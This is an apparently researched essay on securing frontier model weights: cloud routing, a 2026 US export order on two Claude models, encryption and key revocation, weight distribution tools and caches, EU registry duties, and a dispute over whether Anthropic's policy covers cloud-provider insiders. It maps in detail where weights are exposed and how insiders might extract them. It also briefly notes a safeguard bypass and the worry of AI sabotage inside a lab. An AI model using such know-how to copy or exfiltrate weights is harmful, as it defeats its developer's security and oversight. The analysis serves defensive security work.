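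Global routing needs a path from every source region to hosts in many others. If that path carries only customers' requests, and no administrative commands, most of the isolation remains. However, a request can itself exploit flaws like those in Triton. An attacker with an ordinary account could choose global routing, send the same malicious request many times and reach vulnerable hosts in several regions. Varying the serving software between regions would reduce this risk, though different programs can share a flaw through copied code, as happened with ShadowMQ.

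Global routing also bypasses some of the regional restrictions that customers set. A customer can write a rule that blocks requests to a named region, such as Oregon. But for part of its check on a global request, AWS records the destination as "unspecified", so the rule doesn't stop AWS from processing the request in Oregon. The customer has to block "unspecified" instead. A rule that permits only named regions does stop global requests, unless the customer adds "unspecified" to the list. The customer's log entries stay in the source region, which is convenient for everyday monitoring but separates them from the host that processed the request.

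A shared identity system is probably the more serious weakness. By default, an AWS customer's users and permissions apply across regions, so an administrator with broad rights has them in Stockholm as well as Virginia. A developer can use separate accounts for each region, though this makes more work for its engineers. Even then, one system may issue the logins for all of them. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins to email accounts at more than 20 organizations. The organizations had separate accounts, but Microsoft's systems accepted logins signed with that key for all of them.

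### The June 2026 export order

Data laws give companies a reason to send weights abroad, and export controls can forbid it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Channy (2026) announced on AWS's news blog that Fable 5 was available on Bedrock in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, so a copy of the weights was probably in Sweden from the start.

On June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and said that other public models could find the same software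 flaws.

In the letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered every destination, any "foreign person" anywhere, and "deemed" exports, meaning releases of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The operative sentence refers to "the Mythos or Fable models" without specifying whether it means the weights or access to the models.

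The order almost certainly covered the weights. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transfers involved, beginning with sending or taking the model out of the United States. Copying a weights file from Virginia to Stockholm is the clearest example of this. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But he pointed out that a control on weights alone wouldn't affect ordinary users, who never receive them.

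Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as covering access as well as weights, and as banning all access by foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and their foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This supports Anthropic's reading, because those partners presumably used the model through a service, without holding its weights, and would have needed no exemption if the order had covered only weights.

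It is less clear that Commerce had the legal power to restrict access. Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets a reply never sees the weights or the code, so calling this a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". On June 18, four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the legal and factual basis of the order, and on June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

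Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Regional routing couldn't have solved this problem because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, who would still have had access if every request had stayed in the country.

The consequences for copies already abroad are harder to establish. A license was required before a transfer, and the quoted passages don't require anyone to delete weights or return them to the US. But HEAL Security's list includes sending the model from one foreign country to another and transferring it again within the same country. On that reading, a copy in Stockholm could stay there, but moving it to Ireland or handing it to another Swedish operator would need a license. Restarting a replica in the same building probably wouldn't, since US rules define an in-country transfer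 as a change of end use or end user. Letting foreign staff read the weights might well count as a release.

Anthropic's public statements about the order discuss access but don't mention stored copies of the weights. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored its own service the next day, with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft to follow (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The quick return is weak evidence that the weights stayed where they were, because even a terabyte takes only hours to send over a fast link.

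Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But his department kept the right to reimpose it if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* notes. A developer with weights abroad therefore needs to be able to both stop serving users and freeze those weights in place at short notice. If its software automatically copies weights to another country when demand rises, turning off customer access may not be enough to comply.

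## Sending weights to thousands of servers

To freeze its weights in place, a developer has to know where they are, and a single release creates thousands of copies. Suppose a company has trained a trillion-weight model and wants to serve it from several regions on several makes of accelerator. Leading developers don't publish their release procedures in full, but a typical procedure has eight steps, most of which leave a copy of the weights behind.

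| Step | Copy that can remain | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Export from training | The original, at full precision | Researchers and administrators of the training cluster |
| Conversion for each chip | One version per chip type, plus temporary files | Anyone who controls the conversion hosts |
| Signing | None | Nobody new, since the signing service needs only a fingerprint |
| Encryption | The unencrypted input, until someone deletes it | Anyone who controls the conversion hosts |
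| Copying to regional storage | One encrypted file per version and region | Anyone with both the file and its data key |
| Distribution between hosts | Pieces in the memory of the sending hosts | Host administrators, and eavesdroppers if the link is unencrypted |
| Loading | Leftover buffers in ordinary memory, and the working copy in the accelerators | Anyone who controls the host, unless the hardware prevents it |
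| Retirement | Backups, caches and archives | Whoever holds the disks and keys |

### From training to regional storage

A training run regularly saves its state in files called checkpoints, which contain the weights and data needed only for further training. Exporting the model removes that extra data. At two bytes per weight, an exported model with a trillion weights takes up 2 TB. Researchers often keep experimenting with the original checkpoints, so the most precise copy of the weights may stay where the most people have access to it.

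Conversion rounds each weight to one byte, which reduces the file to 1 TB, and rearranges the weights for a particular chip. Engineers can't use one version everywhere. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), from the group that hosts the SGLang serving program, warns that weights prepared for a different GPU generation or software version can load without error and then produce garbage. A company with three makes of chip and two levels of rounding would have six versions to protect. The conversion hosts handle all of them unencrypted, so they need as much protection as the serving hosts.

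The company should then sign and encrypt each version before it leaves the conversion hosts. The signature lets hosts reject an altered file. If the company instead relies on the regional storage service to encrypt files on arrival, that service handles the unencrypted weights.

### Envelope encryption across regions

Envelope encryption protects a file with a data key and the data key with a master key. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* recommends that a program generate the data key on its own machine and send only that key to the key management service, which encrypts ("wraps") it. The program then stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted file. When a host later needs the file, the service returns the data key, but the master key never leaves the service.

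Each region can have its own master key. When Amazon's storage service copies an encrypted file to another region, it decrypts the file's data key and re-encrypts it with the destination's master key, according to AWS. Moving a terabyte of weights to a new master key this way means re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key.

The drawback is that the same data key works in every region. A thief who gets it from a host in Ireland can decrypt a file stolen in Virginia. The company could prevent this by encrypting the weights with a different data key for each region, which takes a few minutes of computing. The benefit is modest, though, because an intruder who can get a region's data key can often get the encrypted weights stored beside it.

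AWS also offers multi-region keys, which are identical master keys in several regions. They avoid re-wrapping data keys if a company encrypts the files with its own software before uploading them, but Amazon's storage service re-wraps the data keys it copies even when the two master keys are identical. AWS's *Security considerations for multi-Region keys* warns that keys in several regions may be able to decrypt the same file, and that auditors have to reconcile logs from all of those regions. Disabling the key in one region doesn't disable its copies in other regions. AWS considers single-region keys the best fit for most purposes, and that seems right for weights too.

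### CryptoTensors

Model files often use the Safetensors format, which has a short header followed by the weights. The header lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix in a layer). *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) adds encryption to this format. Its prototype encrypts each tensor with its own random 256-bit key, then encrypts those keys with a master key and stores them in the header. The header is signed so that changes can be detected, but it stays readable so that loading software can still find and decrypt one tensor at a time. The readable tensor names and shapes reveal much of the model's architecture, which a thief would need to run it.

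The header also contains an access policy with local and remote rules. The loading program checks the local rules, which might require a particular device. Before releasing the master key, a remote key broker checks the remote rules against measurements from the machine, which can include an attestation report. Only the remote rules are likely to stop a capable thief, since anyone who controls the machine can use a loader that ignores the local ones.

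If the check succeeds, the broker sends the master key to the host. This is weaker than Google Cloud's procedure, in which a host receives only the data key it requested. An intruder on a CryptoTensors host could take the master key and decrypt every tensor in the file, along with any other file that uses the same master key. Sending the master key also prevents the owner from using the separate tensor keys to limit each host to its own part of a model spread over several hosts.

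Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the file but not the keys, and that the broker is trustworthy. CryptoTensors therefore protects files in storage and in transit, but not on a running host, where the loader keeps the decrypted tensors in memory.

The prototype loads models slowly. Qwen3-32B, an open model of about 65 GB, took 7.6 seconds to load into the serving program vLLM without encryption and 111.9 seconds with it. At the encrypted rate, a terabyte would take about 28 minutes. Once loaded, the model ran at almost the same speed, generating 42.9 tokens per second with encryption and 43.1 without.

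Most of the loading delay comes from the prototype's code. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds. Almost all the rest was spent copying data in memory and converting it for Python. The comparison also makes the unencrypted version look faster than it would be when loading from disk. The test server's mechanical disk couldn't have supplied 65 GB in 7.6 seconds, so the file was presumably already in memory.

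The copying affects security as well as speed. Loading the 300 MiB tensor used nearly 900 MiB of memory at its peak because the prototype briefly held one encrypted copy and two decrypted ones. Unless the software overwrites the decrypted copies, fragments of the weights can stay in memory after loading.

### Getting a terabyte onto every host

A link that carries 100 gigabits per second moves a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, in 80 seconds, not counting decryption. Decrypting a terabyte would take about three minutes at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for decryption alone. If that was the speed of one processor core, 16 cores could do it in 11 seconds, and they could start while the file was still arriving, so encryption need not slow loading much.

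The number of replicas is a bigger problem. Sending 1 TB to each of 16,000 replicas, the middle estimate for a large fleet, would take 15 days over a single 100-gigabit link. With peer-to-peer distribution, each replica that has the weights passes them on to another, so the number of copies doubles every 80 seconds. Reaching 16,000 replicas takes fourteen doublings, or 19 minutes. Real systems use many links at once and forward pieces as they arrive, so they can be much faster.

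Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the openly published Kimi models, built checkpoint-engine to send weights to many servers quickly. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks and the servers running those attempts repeatedly need new weights. It can also supply weights to new replicas in a fleet that is already serving requests.

Checkpoint-engine, a weight-update tool, holds pieces of the weights in the hosts' ordinary memory. To update a fleet, it copies the pieces into accelerator memory and broadcasts them to all the hosts, where each serving program takes the parts it needs. According to the project's documentation on PyPI, *checkpoint-engine is a lightweight, decoupling and efficient weight update middleware*, updating Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, takes about 20 seconds across thousands of GPUs.

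| Kimi K2 update on Nvidia H20 GPUs | Broadcast to all replicas | Peer-to-peer, to at most 16 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 replica (16 GPUs) | 14.4 s | 17.5 s |
| 16 replicas (256 GPUs) | 16.0 s | 16.8 s |

Increasing the number of replicas 16-fold added less than two seconds to the broadcast. The peer-to-peer method sends weights to a new replica's GPUs from the main memory of existing hosts, so the existing replicas can keep answering requests.

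The documentation on PyPI describes no encryption of the weights, no signature on them and no check on which machines may request them. It includes a signed record of the software package's origin, but that record doesn't cover the weights. A new host can join by loading a metadata file saved by the existing hosts. The setup example also has the serving program listen on every network interface, in developer mode. Moonshot seems to rely on a private network to block unauthorized access, which is reasonable for a model that anyone can download. A company with secret weights would have to add the missing protections.

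Peer-to-peer copying of decrypted weights also bypasses the key management service. A replica that copies weights from a neighbor's memory doesn't request a data key, so the service can't deny or log its access. It is safer for hosts to share pieces of the encrypted file and for each host to request the key itself. If decryption took 11 seconds and didn't overlap with the transfer, a 16-second update would take 27 seconds.

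Some fast methods also leave the receiving host with little control. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a system in which each training GPU writes weights directly into the memory of the inference GPUs, while the receiving machines "remain unaware of the transfer". Anything with permission to write to that memory can therefore alter the model, and software on the receiving host can check the weights only after they have been written.

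Weights can sometimes also be sent quickly without extra copies. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending weights from training GPUs to inference GPUs without an intermediate copy in ordinary memory or remote storage. This leaves fewer copies for an intruder to find, but it needs a fast network between the training cluster and the inference hosts. A company that used this method for a public service would be connecting its training cluster to the hosts that run the service, which it might otherwise keep separate.

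### Warm caches

To avoid repeating all this whenever a program crashes, operators keep a nearby copy of the weights, called a warm cache. LMSYS measured the benefit for Ling-2.6-1T, a model of about 1 TB, on one host with eight GPUs. Starting the serving program took 8.8 minutes, including 495 seconds to load the weights from the host's own disk. LMSYS then added a separate program that keeps the weights in GPU memory when the serving program stops. The next start took about 32 seconds, including 0.63 seconds to load the weights.

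Suppose an operator restarts 16,000 replicas of 64 GPUs each to install a security fix, and each GPU costs $2 an hour. The idle GPUs would cost about $300,000 if each restart took 8.8 minutes, but about $18,000 if it took 32 seconds. Faster restarts also help security, because operators can install urgent fixes with less disruption.

Each type of cache exposes the weights in a different way:

| Cache | What it survives | Main exposure |
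|---|---|---|
| Host's own disk | Loss of power | Theft, repair or disposal of the disk |
| Shared storage for a group of hosts | Failure of any one host | One stolen login may open it to many machines |
| Ordinary memory | A crash of the serving program | Administrators, crash dumps and other programs on the host |
| Accelerator memory | A crash of the serving program | Other programs that can connect to the cache |

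In LMSYS's design, the serving program requests the weights through a local socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine, and receives direct access to the GPU memory that holds them. Before connecting, it checks that settings such as the model version, number format and GPU type match. This prevents accidental mismatches but not theft, since a malicious program could supply the right settings. Operating system permissions may keep such a program from reaching the socket, but LMSYS lists "security hardening" as future work. Several services can also share one cached copy of the weights, so an intruder who breaks into the least protected service may be able to read the weights they all use.

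If the disk cache is encrypted, the host needs the data key again after a restart. If the key service fails during a power cut, no replica in the region can recover. To avoid this dependency, operators may be tempted to store the data key on the host or leave the cache unencrypted, but then a stolen disk could be enough to obtain the weights.

### Why revoking a key doesn't erase the weights

Disabling a master key stops the key service from unwrapping any more data keys, but it doesn't affect data keys that hosts already have. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a running server. The server's hardware keeps the data key while the disk is attached, so the server can still read and write after the owner disables the master key. Access fails only when someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again.

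Revoking a key doesn't cut off a host's access to weights it has already loaded, because the host has decrypted them and no longer needs any key. Replacing the master key doesn't help either, since the old data key still decrypts the old file.

To remove a model from a region, the company first has to disable the master key, so that no host can load a new copy from the encrypted file. It then has to stop peer-to-peer transfers, shut down the replicas and clear the caches. On a host with LMSYS's cache, it has to stop the cache program as well as the serving program, because the weights stay in GPU memory until both stop. If the company only needs to freeze the weights, in response to something like the June export order, it can leave replicas running, but any that crash may be unable to restart.

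Encryption makes retirement easier. Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them, and flash drives can keep old data where ordinary software can't reach it. If the company destroys the master key and every unwrapped copy of the data key, all the encrypted leftovers become useless, including any it has forgotten. The company still has to find and wipe any unencrypted leftovers.

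On rented machines, another company may be responsible for wiping the caches. Nvidia's blueprint for inference at partner clouds includes caches on each host, shared caches and direct transfers between GPUs. Wiping storage is covered in a separate set of platform requirements, which divides duties between the infrastructure supplier and the company running the inference software. A developer's contracts need to specify who wipes each cache and what proof they provide.

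A company may keep a model's weights after retiring it from service. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Archived weights don't need to be online or in many places, so the company can protect them much better than weights on a serving fleet.

### Accounting for every copy

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security provisions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, apply to the most advanced models. Signatories agree to keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" where they store weights. They also agree to:

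- control access on every device that stores weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device;
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security and keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects keys inside a computer;
- decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

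The Code calls these "unreleased" parameters, but the duties last until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so they cover archived models and closed models that millions of people use. The Code exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public, so many archived models will eventually qualify.

Under these standards, caching unencrypted weights on disk would be a problem, while caching them in ordinary or GPU memory could be acceptable. Sending unencrypted weights between hosts, as checkpoint-engine appears to do, would be hard to reconcile with the rule on transit. Signatories can replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but they must justify the change in a report to the EU's AI Office. A company that keeps its master keys in a cloud key service instead of a Trusted Platform Module would presumably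 have to provide such a justification.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta hasn't, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and fine developers of the most advanced models up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The registry is internal, so outsiders can't check how complete it is.

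The Code doesn't prescribe a format for the registry. A useful entry would record the model version and its fingerprint, the provider, region and device, whether the copy is encrypted and with which key, who or what created it, and when it should expire. The deployment software would write the entry before making the copy, and the key service would refuse keys to any host without one. The entry would stay open until there was evidence that the copy had been deleted.

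People couldn't keep such a registry by hand. With 64 accelerators per replica and eight per host, 16,000 replicas would occupy 128,000 hosts. If each host had part of the model on disk, in ordinary memory and in its accelerators, one version would need three entries per host, or 384,000 in total. Many of these would change whenever a replica moved or restarted. The Code applies to places where weights are "stored" but leaves open whether accelerator memory counts. A company could reasonably record running replicas as groups and reserve individual entries for disks, which keep the weights when a host is switched off.

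The company also needs to check the registry against other records, because software can fail to report a copy and a thief won't report one. It can compare the registry with storage listings, network traffic and the key service's log, and scan disks for files with known fingerprints. Each method has gaps. A fingerprint doesn't match a version that someone has converted or re-encrypted. The key log shows when a host obtained a data key, but AWS notes that an attached disk can then stay in use for months without another request. Copies passed directly from one host's memory to another's don't appear in the key log, so the transfer software has to report them.

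## Claude at three cloud providers and the dispute over insiders

A complete registry of Claude's weights would include many machines that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where Anthropic relies on the owner's guards, staff and logs. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this arrangement probably broke a promise in Anthropic's own safety policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

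1. Anthropic's policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude's weights run in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its own espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore not protected against espionage teams at three of the world's largest companies, and had not kept its promise.

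Habryka wanted to establish whether the policy constrained Anthropic at all. He did not think hosting Claude this way was especially reckless. Two Anthropic employees replied in the comments.

### The promise and the May 2025 change

The promise comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives in full the security standard in force when Habryka wrote. That standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

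Anthropic listed the attackers it meant, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees" and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days. The list did not exempt cloud providers by name. Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment.

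A footnote to the term "internal employees" exempted "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as insiders who have access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group. Anthropic adopted the new wording on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated the new protections for Claude Opus 4. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) called the change a minor revision.

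Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the reasons in its changelog. The weapons risk that the standard addressed came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than from theft. Anthropic thought the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft made little difference. For models that automate AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI inside the company.

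The argument about weapons is incomplete, because a single thief can publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards. Leaving insiders out of the threat model can also weaken protection against outsiders, since criminals often get in by hijacking an employee's account. Requiring a second person's approval helps against both, but a company that isn't trying to stop its own privileged staff may leave gaps that a hacker with their credentials can use.

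Anthropic gave a different reason in its February 2026 risk report, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. This makes the timing of the change look less like a coincidence, though it doesn't establish that Anthropic was failing to meet the stricter standard in May 2025.

### Who counts as an insider

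Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every deployment environment, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether that meant a provider couldn't extract the weights even with an executive's backing. Clinton answered that the May 2025 change dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also considered the threat out of scope.

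Clinton's two answers are compatible because Anthropic can apply the same protections everywhere if they don't have to stop sophisticated insiders. Whether Anthropic kept its promise then depends on whether a provider's staff count as insiders, and three possible definitions of "insider" came up in the exchange.

| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | Does the promise cover a cloud technician who can reach a Claude host? |
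|---|---|
| Anyone, at any company, with access to systems that process weights | No |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorized access to the weights themselves | Yes |
| Anthropic's own staff with access to systems that process weights | Yes |

Karnofsky defended a broad meaning of "insider" by citing a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that counts contractors, vendors and repair staff as insiders. Another commenter searched RAND's report on weight theft and found one passage that gave company employees as an example of insiders, which implies there are other kinds. Almost everywhere else, the report mentions only employees.

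Habryka had the better case on the wording. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees" and justified the change by saying that few employees could steal the weights. That reason doesn't apply to the staff of three cloud providers. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some security background, and reported that none shared Karnofsky's reading. He estimated about a 75% chance that a neutral judge would agree with him.

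The definitions also differ in how many people they exclude. Habryka guessed that the broad one excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that most of those excluded would be inside Anthropic, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to weights. Neither had a count. To illustrate with an invented rate, if each person had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights, the chance of a theft in a year would be under 1% with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500.

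Karnofsky then gave up much of the broad definition. He had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people with authorized access to the weights, and he asked around but still didn't know why the policy referred to "systems" instead. He later wrote that he considered partners' employees with physical access but no authorization to be in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he wasn't familiar with all the details of how it had vetted its partners. On this reading, Anthropic did promise protection against most of the people Habryka was worried about, and the remaining question is whether those people could get the weights.

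The exemption for about ten powerful non-state groups may fit the cloud providers better than the one for insiders. Habryka rejected it because the theft wouldn't require any zero-days, and because a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to ten. But the exemption depends on what a group is able to do, whichever method it uses. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have the money and security researchers to develop zero-day attacks, so they could be three of the ten. Neither Anthropic employee made this argument in the exchange, and it would have been an awkward one, since the promise would then not cover theft by the companies that physically hold the weights.

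### Where the weights are

Habryka inferred the location of the weights from the many regions where each cloud offers Claude. For Amazon, this probably overstates the number of sites, since a region that accepts requests may only forward them. The weights are still spread over several countries, in commercial regions that Amazon also uses for ordinary customers.

The inference was weaker for Microsoft. Anthropic's developer documentation described the Claude models in Foundry, Microsoft's model catalog, as running on Anthropic's own infrastructure, with Azure providing access and billing. Claude had joined Foundry on the day Habryka published, and he took this to mean that Microsoft's data centers now held the weights. He added that those data centers had a reputation for weaker security, so attackers well below the level of a state might now succeed, although he was "really not confident"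 of this. Anthropic also agreed that day to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity, so weights were likely to reach Microsoft's data centers eventually.

### What Bedrock and Nitro block

AWS's documentation describes how Bedrock separates the companies involved. In each region, Amazon's Bedrock team owns a deployment account for each model provider. When Anthropic delivers a model, Bedrock copies it and its serving software into the account. Anthropic has no access to the account, so it can't see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers. Customers can send requests to the model but can't download it.

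This arrangement protects customers from Anthropic and keeps customers from taking the weights. It also stops a hacker who takes over an Anthropic employee's account from using it to log in to Bedrock and copy the weights. But it doesn't protect the weights from Amazon, which owns the account that holds them. Anthropic also can't monitor the hosts itself, so it would depend on Amazon to notice a theft by Amazon staff.

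For this reason Anthropic has to ask partners for "equivalent" controls. It lists nine, including multi-party code review, audit logging, penetration testing, approval of access to model deployments, and protection against insider threats. The last shows that Anthropic did consider theft by a partner's staff. The list doesn't include limits on outgoing traffic, which Anthropic has described as one of its more unusual defenses, or any controls on physical access. It may be incomplete, but it is the most specific public account of what Clinton's "no exceptions" means in practice.

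Anthropic's description of the attacks it prepared for has a similar gap, since it does not include a cloud provider attacking its own customer. Anthropic names cloud providers as possible victims of a supply-chain attack, and it gives office break-ins and coercion of employees as examples of physical attacks.

Amazon's main technical defense against its own staff is the Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its rented servers. Nitro moves storage, networking and management onto separate cards and leaves only a very small control program on the main processor. Amazon's operators cannot log in to the underlying machine. They manage it through a fixed set of commands that require authorization and are logged, and none of them reads a customer's memory. Amazon has written this into its service terms. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Amazon and found no gaps that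 would undermine the claims.

Nitro therefore rules out the easiest version of Habryka's scenario, in which a well-placed administrator logs in and copies the weights. Physical access to a server doesn't give a technician a login either. But Nitro protects the customer who rents a server, and on Bedrock that customer is Amazon's own Bedrock team. Whether someone on that team can log in depends on the software the team installs, which Nitro doesn't control.

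Mantle, a newer serving system for Bedrock, is meant to remove this access too. According to AWS, Mantle has no remote login tools, runs only signed software, and uses attestation for the parts that handle weights. To read the weights of a model served this way, a member of the Bedrock team would have to get malicious code through review and signing.

Amazon designs the Nitro hardware, signs its attestation reports and runs the key management service that relies on them. These checks are good at catching one dishonest employee because the rest of the company enforces them, but an order from senior management is harder to catch. If management sent a new deployment to a rigged machine, as Habryka suggested, Anthropic would have no independent way to detect it.

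### What physical access adds

All three providers publicly describe extensive controls on entry to their data centers. Amazon requires a business reason for each visit and limits how long the permission lasts. Microsoft has cameras on the front and back of every server rack and screens people with metal detectors when they leave the server floor. Google has published a paper on protecting the software on a machine from someone within arm's reach of it, with measures such as restricting technicians to the machines they have been assigned to repair.

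A technician acting alone would struggle to get past these controls, but an executive who can instruct the guards, camera operators and people who keep the logs has a much better chance. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras at the inference machines or tamper-proof records of who had touched them. He argued that even with such records, Anthropic would find it hard to confirm that the machines were where the provider claimed.

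The exchange didn't settle whether physical access is enough to extract the weights. Habryka's main evidence was the paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs on confidential inference, which recommends protections that he believed most data centers lacked. Researchers have also broken protected hardware with physical attacks. Karnofsky guessed that extraction would be quite difficult for people who could log in to the same machines without authorization, but he wasn't confident. Other commenters objected that Habryka hadn't shown that the providers' existing controls were inadequate.

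With months to prepare and the hardware maker's help, a skilled team could probably extract the weights. Habryka's claim that this could be done "without too much difficulty" is less well supported. A frontier model may be split over several hosts, and accelerator memory is usually sealed in the same package as the chip, which makes it hard to tap. Changing the firmware or the loading software would probably be easier than attaching probes, but it would take engineers as well as technicians, so more people would know about the theft.

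### Contracts, audits and the risk of being caught

Karnofsky doubted that the three companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

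One person with no inside knowledge guessed these figures. The year has passed without any public report of an attempt, but that was the likely outcome under a 6% forecast, and a successful theft might stay secret. A 6% chance of an attempt would still be a large risk. If half the attempts succeeded, they would add 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing the weights, about as much as three trust domains at the invented 1% each.

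In a discussion on Twitter, the entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that the damage to Microsoft from being caught would far exceed any gain. Habryka replied with an example in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude's weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value, so the theft pays only if being caught would cost less than 30%. Habryka cited Volkswagen as a company that committed an enormous fraud despite the risk. It lost about a third of its share value within days when its emissions cheating became public in 2015. A loss that large would make the theft a slightly losing bet even on Habryka's favorable assumptions.

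The executives would also risk prison, because stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States, with sentences of up to ten years. A company can be fined up to three times the value of what it stole. Amazon and Google would harm a company they have invested billions of dollars in, and all three providers would harm a customer that buys their computing capacity. Other customers would have reason to doubt that their own data was safe.

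A theft that involved many people would be difficult to keep secret. If it needed 20 people and each had a 95% chance of staying silent (an invented figure), the chance that all of them did would be 36%. The provider would also have trouble using the weights openly, because people could compare a renamed copy of Claude with the original. It would be more likely to study the model's design or use it quietly to train other models.

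Contracts make some of these penalties easier to impose. They can give Anthropic a right to prompt notice of a breach, access to logs and agreed damages, but they only help if Anthropic finds out about the breach. The terms of its cloud contracts are mostly confidential, and Clinton declined to discuss specific partnerships.

Audits are most useful against individual employees. For certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an auditor samples records to check, for example, that someone approved each visit to a server room and that former employees lost their access. The auditor relies largely on evidence from the provider, so senior managers willing to falsify entry logs could also falsify what the auditor sees, although they would need still more people to help.

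Deterrence also works much better against Amazon as a company than against one of its employees, because an engineer whom a foreign state has bribed or threatened doesn't worry about Amazon's share price. Technical and procedural controls are strongest against this kind of lone insider, and the fear of exposure is most effective at deterring a conspiracy led by executives. That probably makes a small group of privileged employees, acting together without management's knowledge, a more realistic threat than the one Habryka described.

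### How later policies treat partners

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify who counted as an insider. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept corporate espionage in scope and again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, but didn't specify whether they had to work for Anthropic. In the same report, Anthropic listed Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure as channels for all of its major commercial models. It excluded sophisticated insiders again in its August report.

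Anthropic rewrote the RSP that February. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, no longer requires Anthropic to document how models meet the security standard in a partner's environment. Instead, Anthropic commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections or stronger ones, and requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Outsiders can therefore no longer cite a specific duty concerning clouds, as Habryka did.

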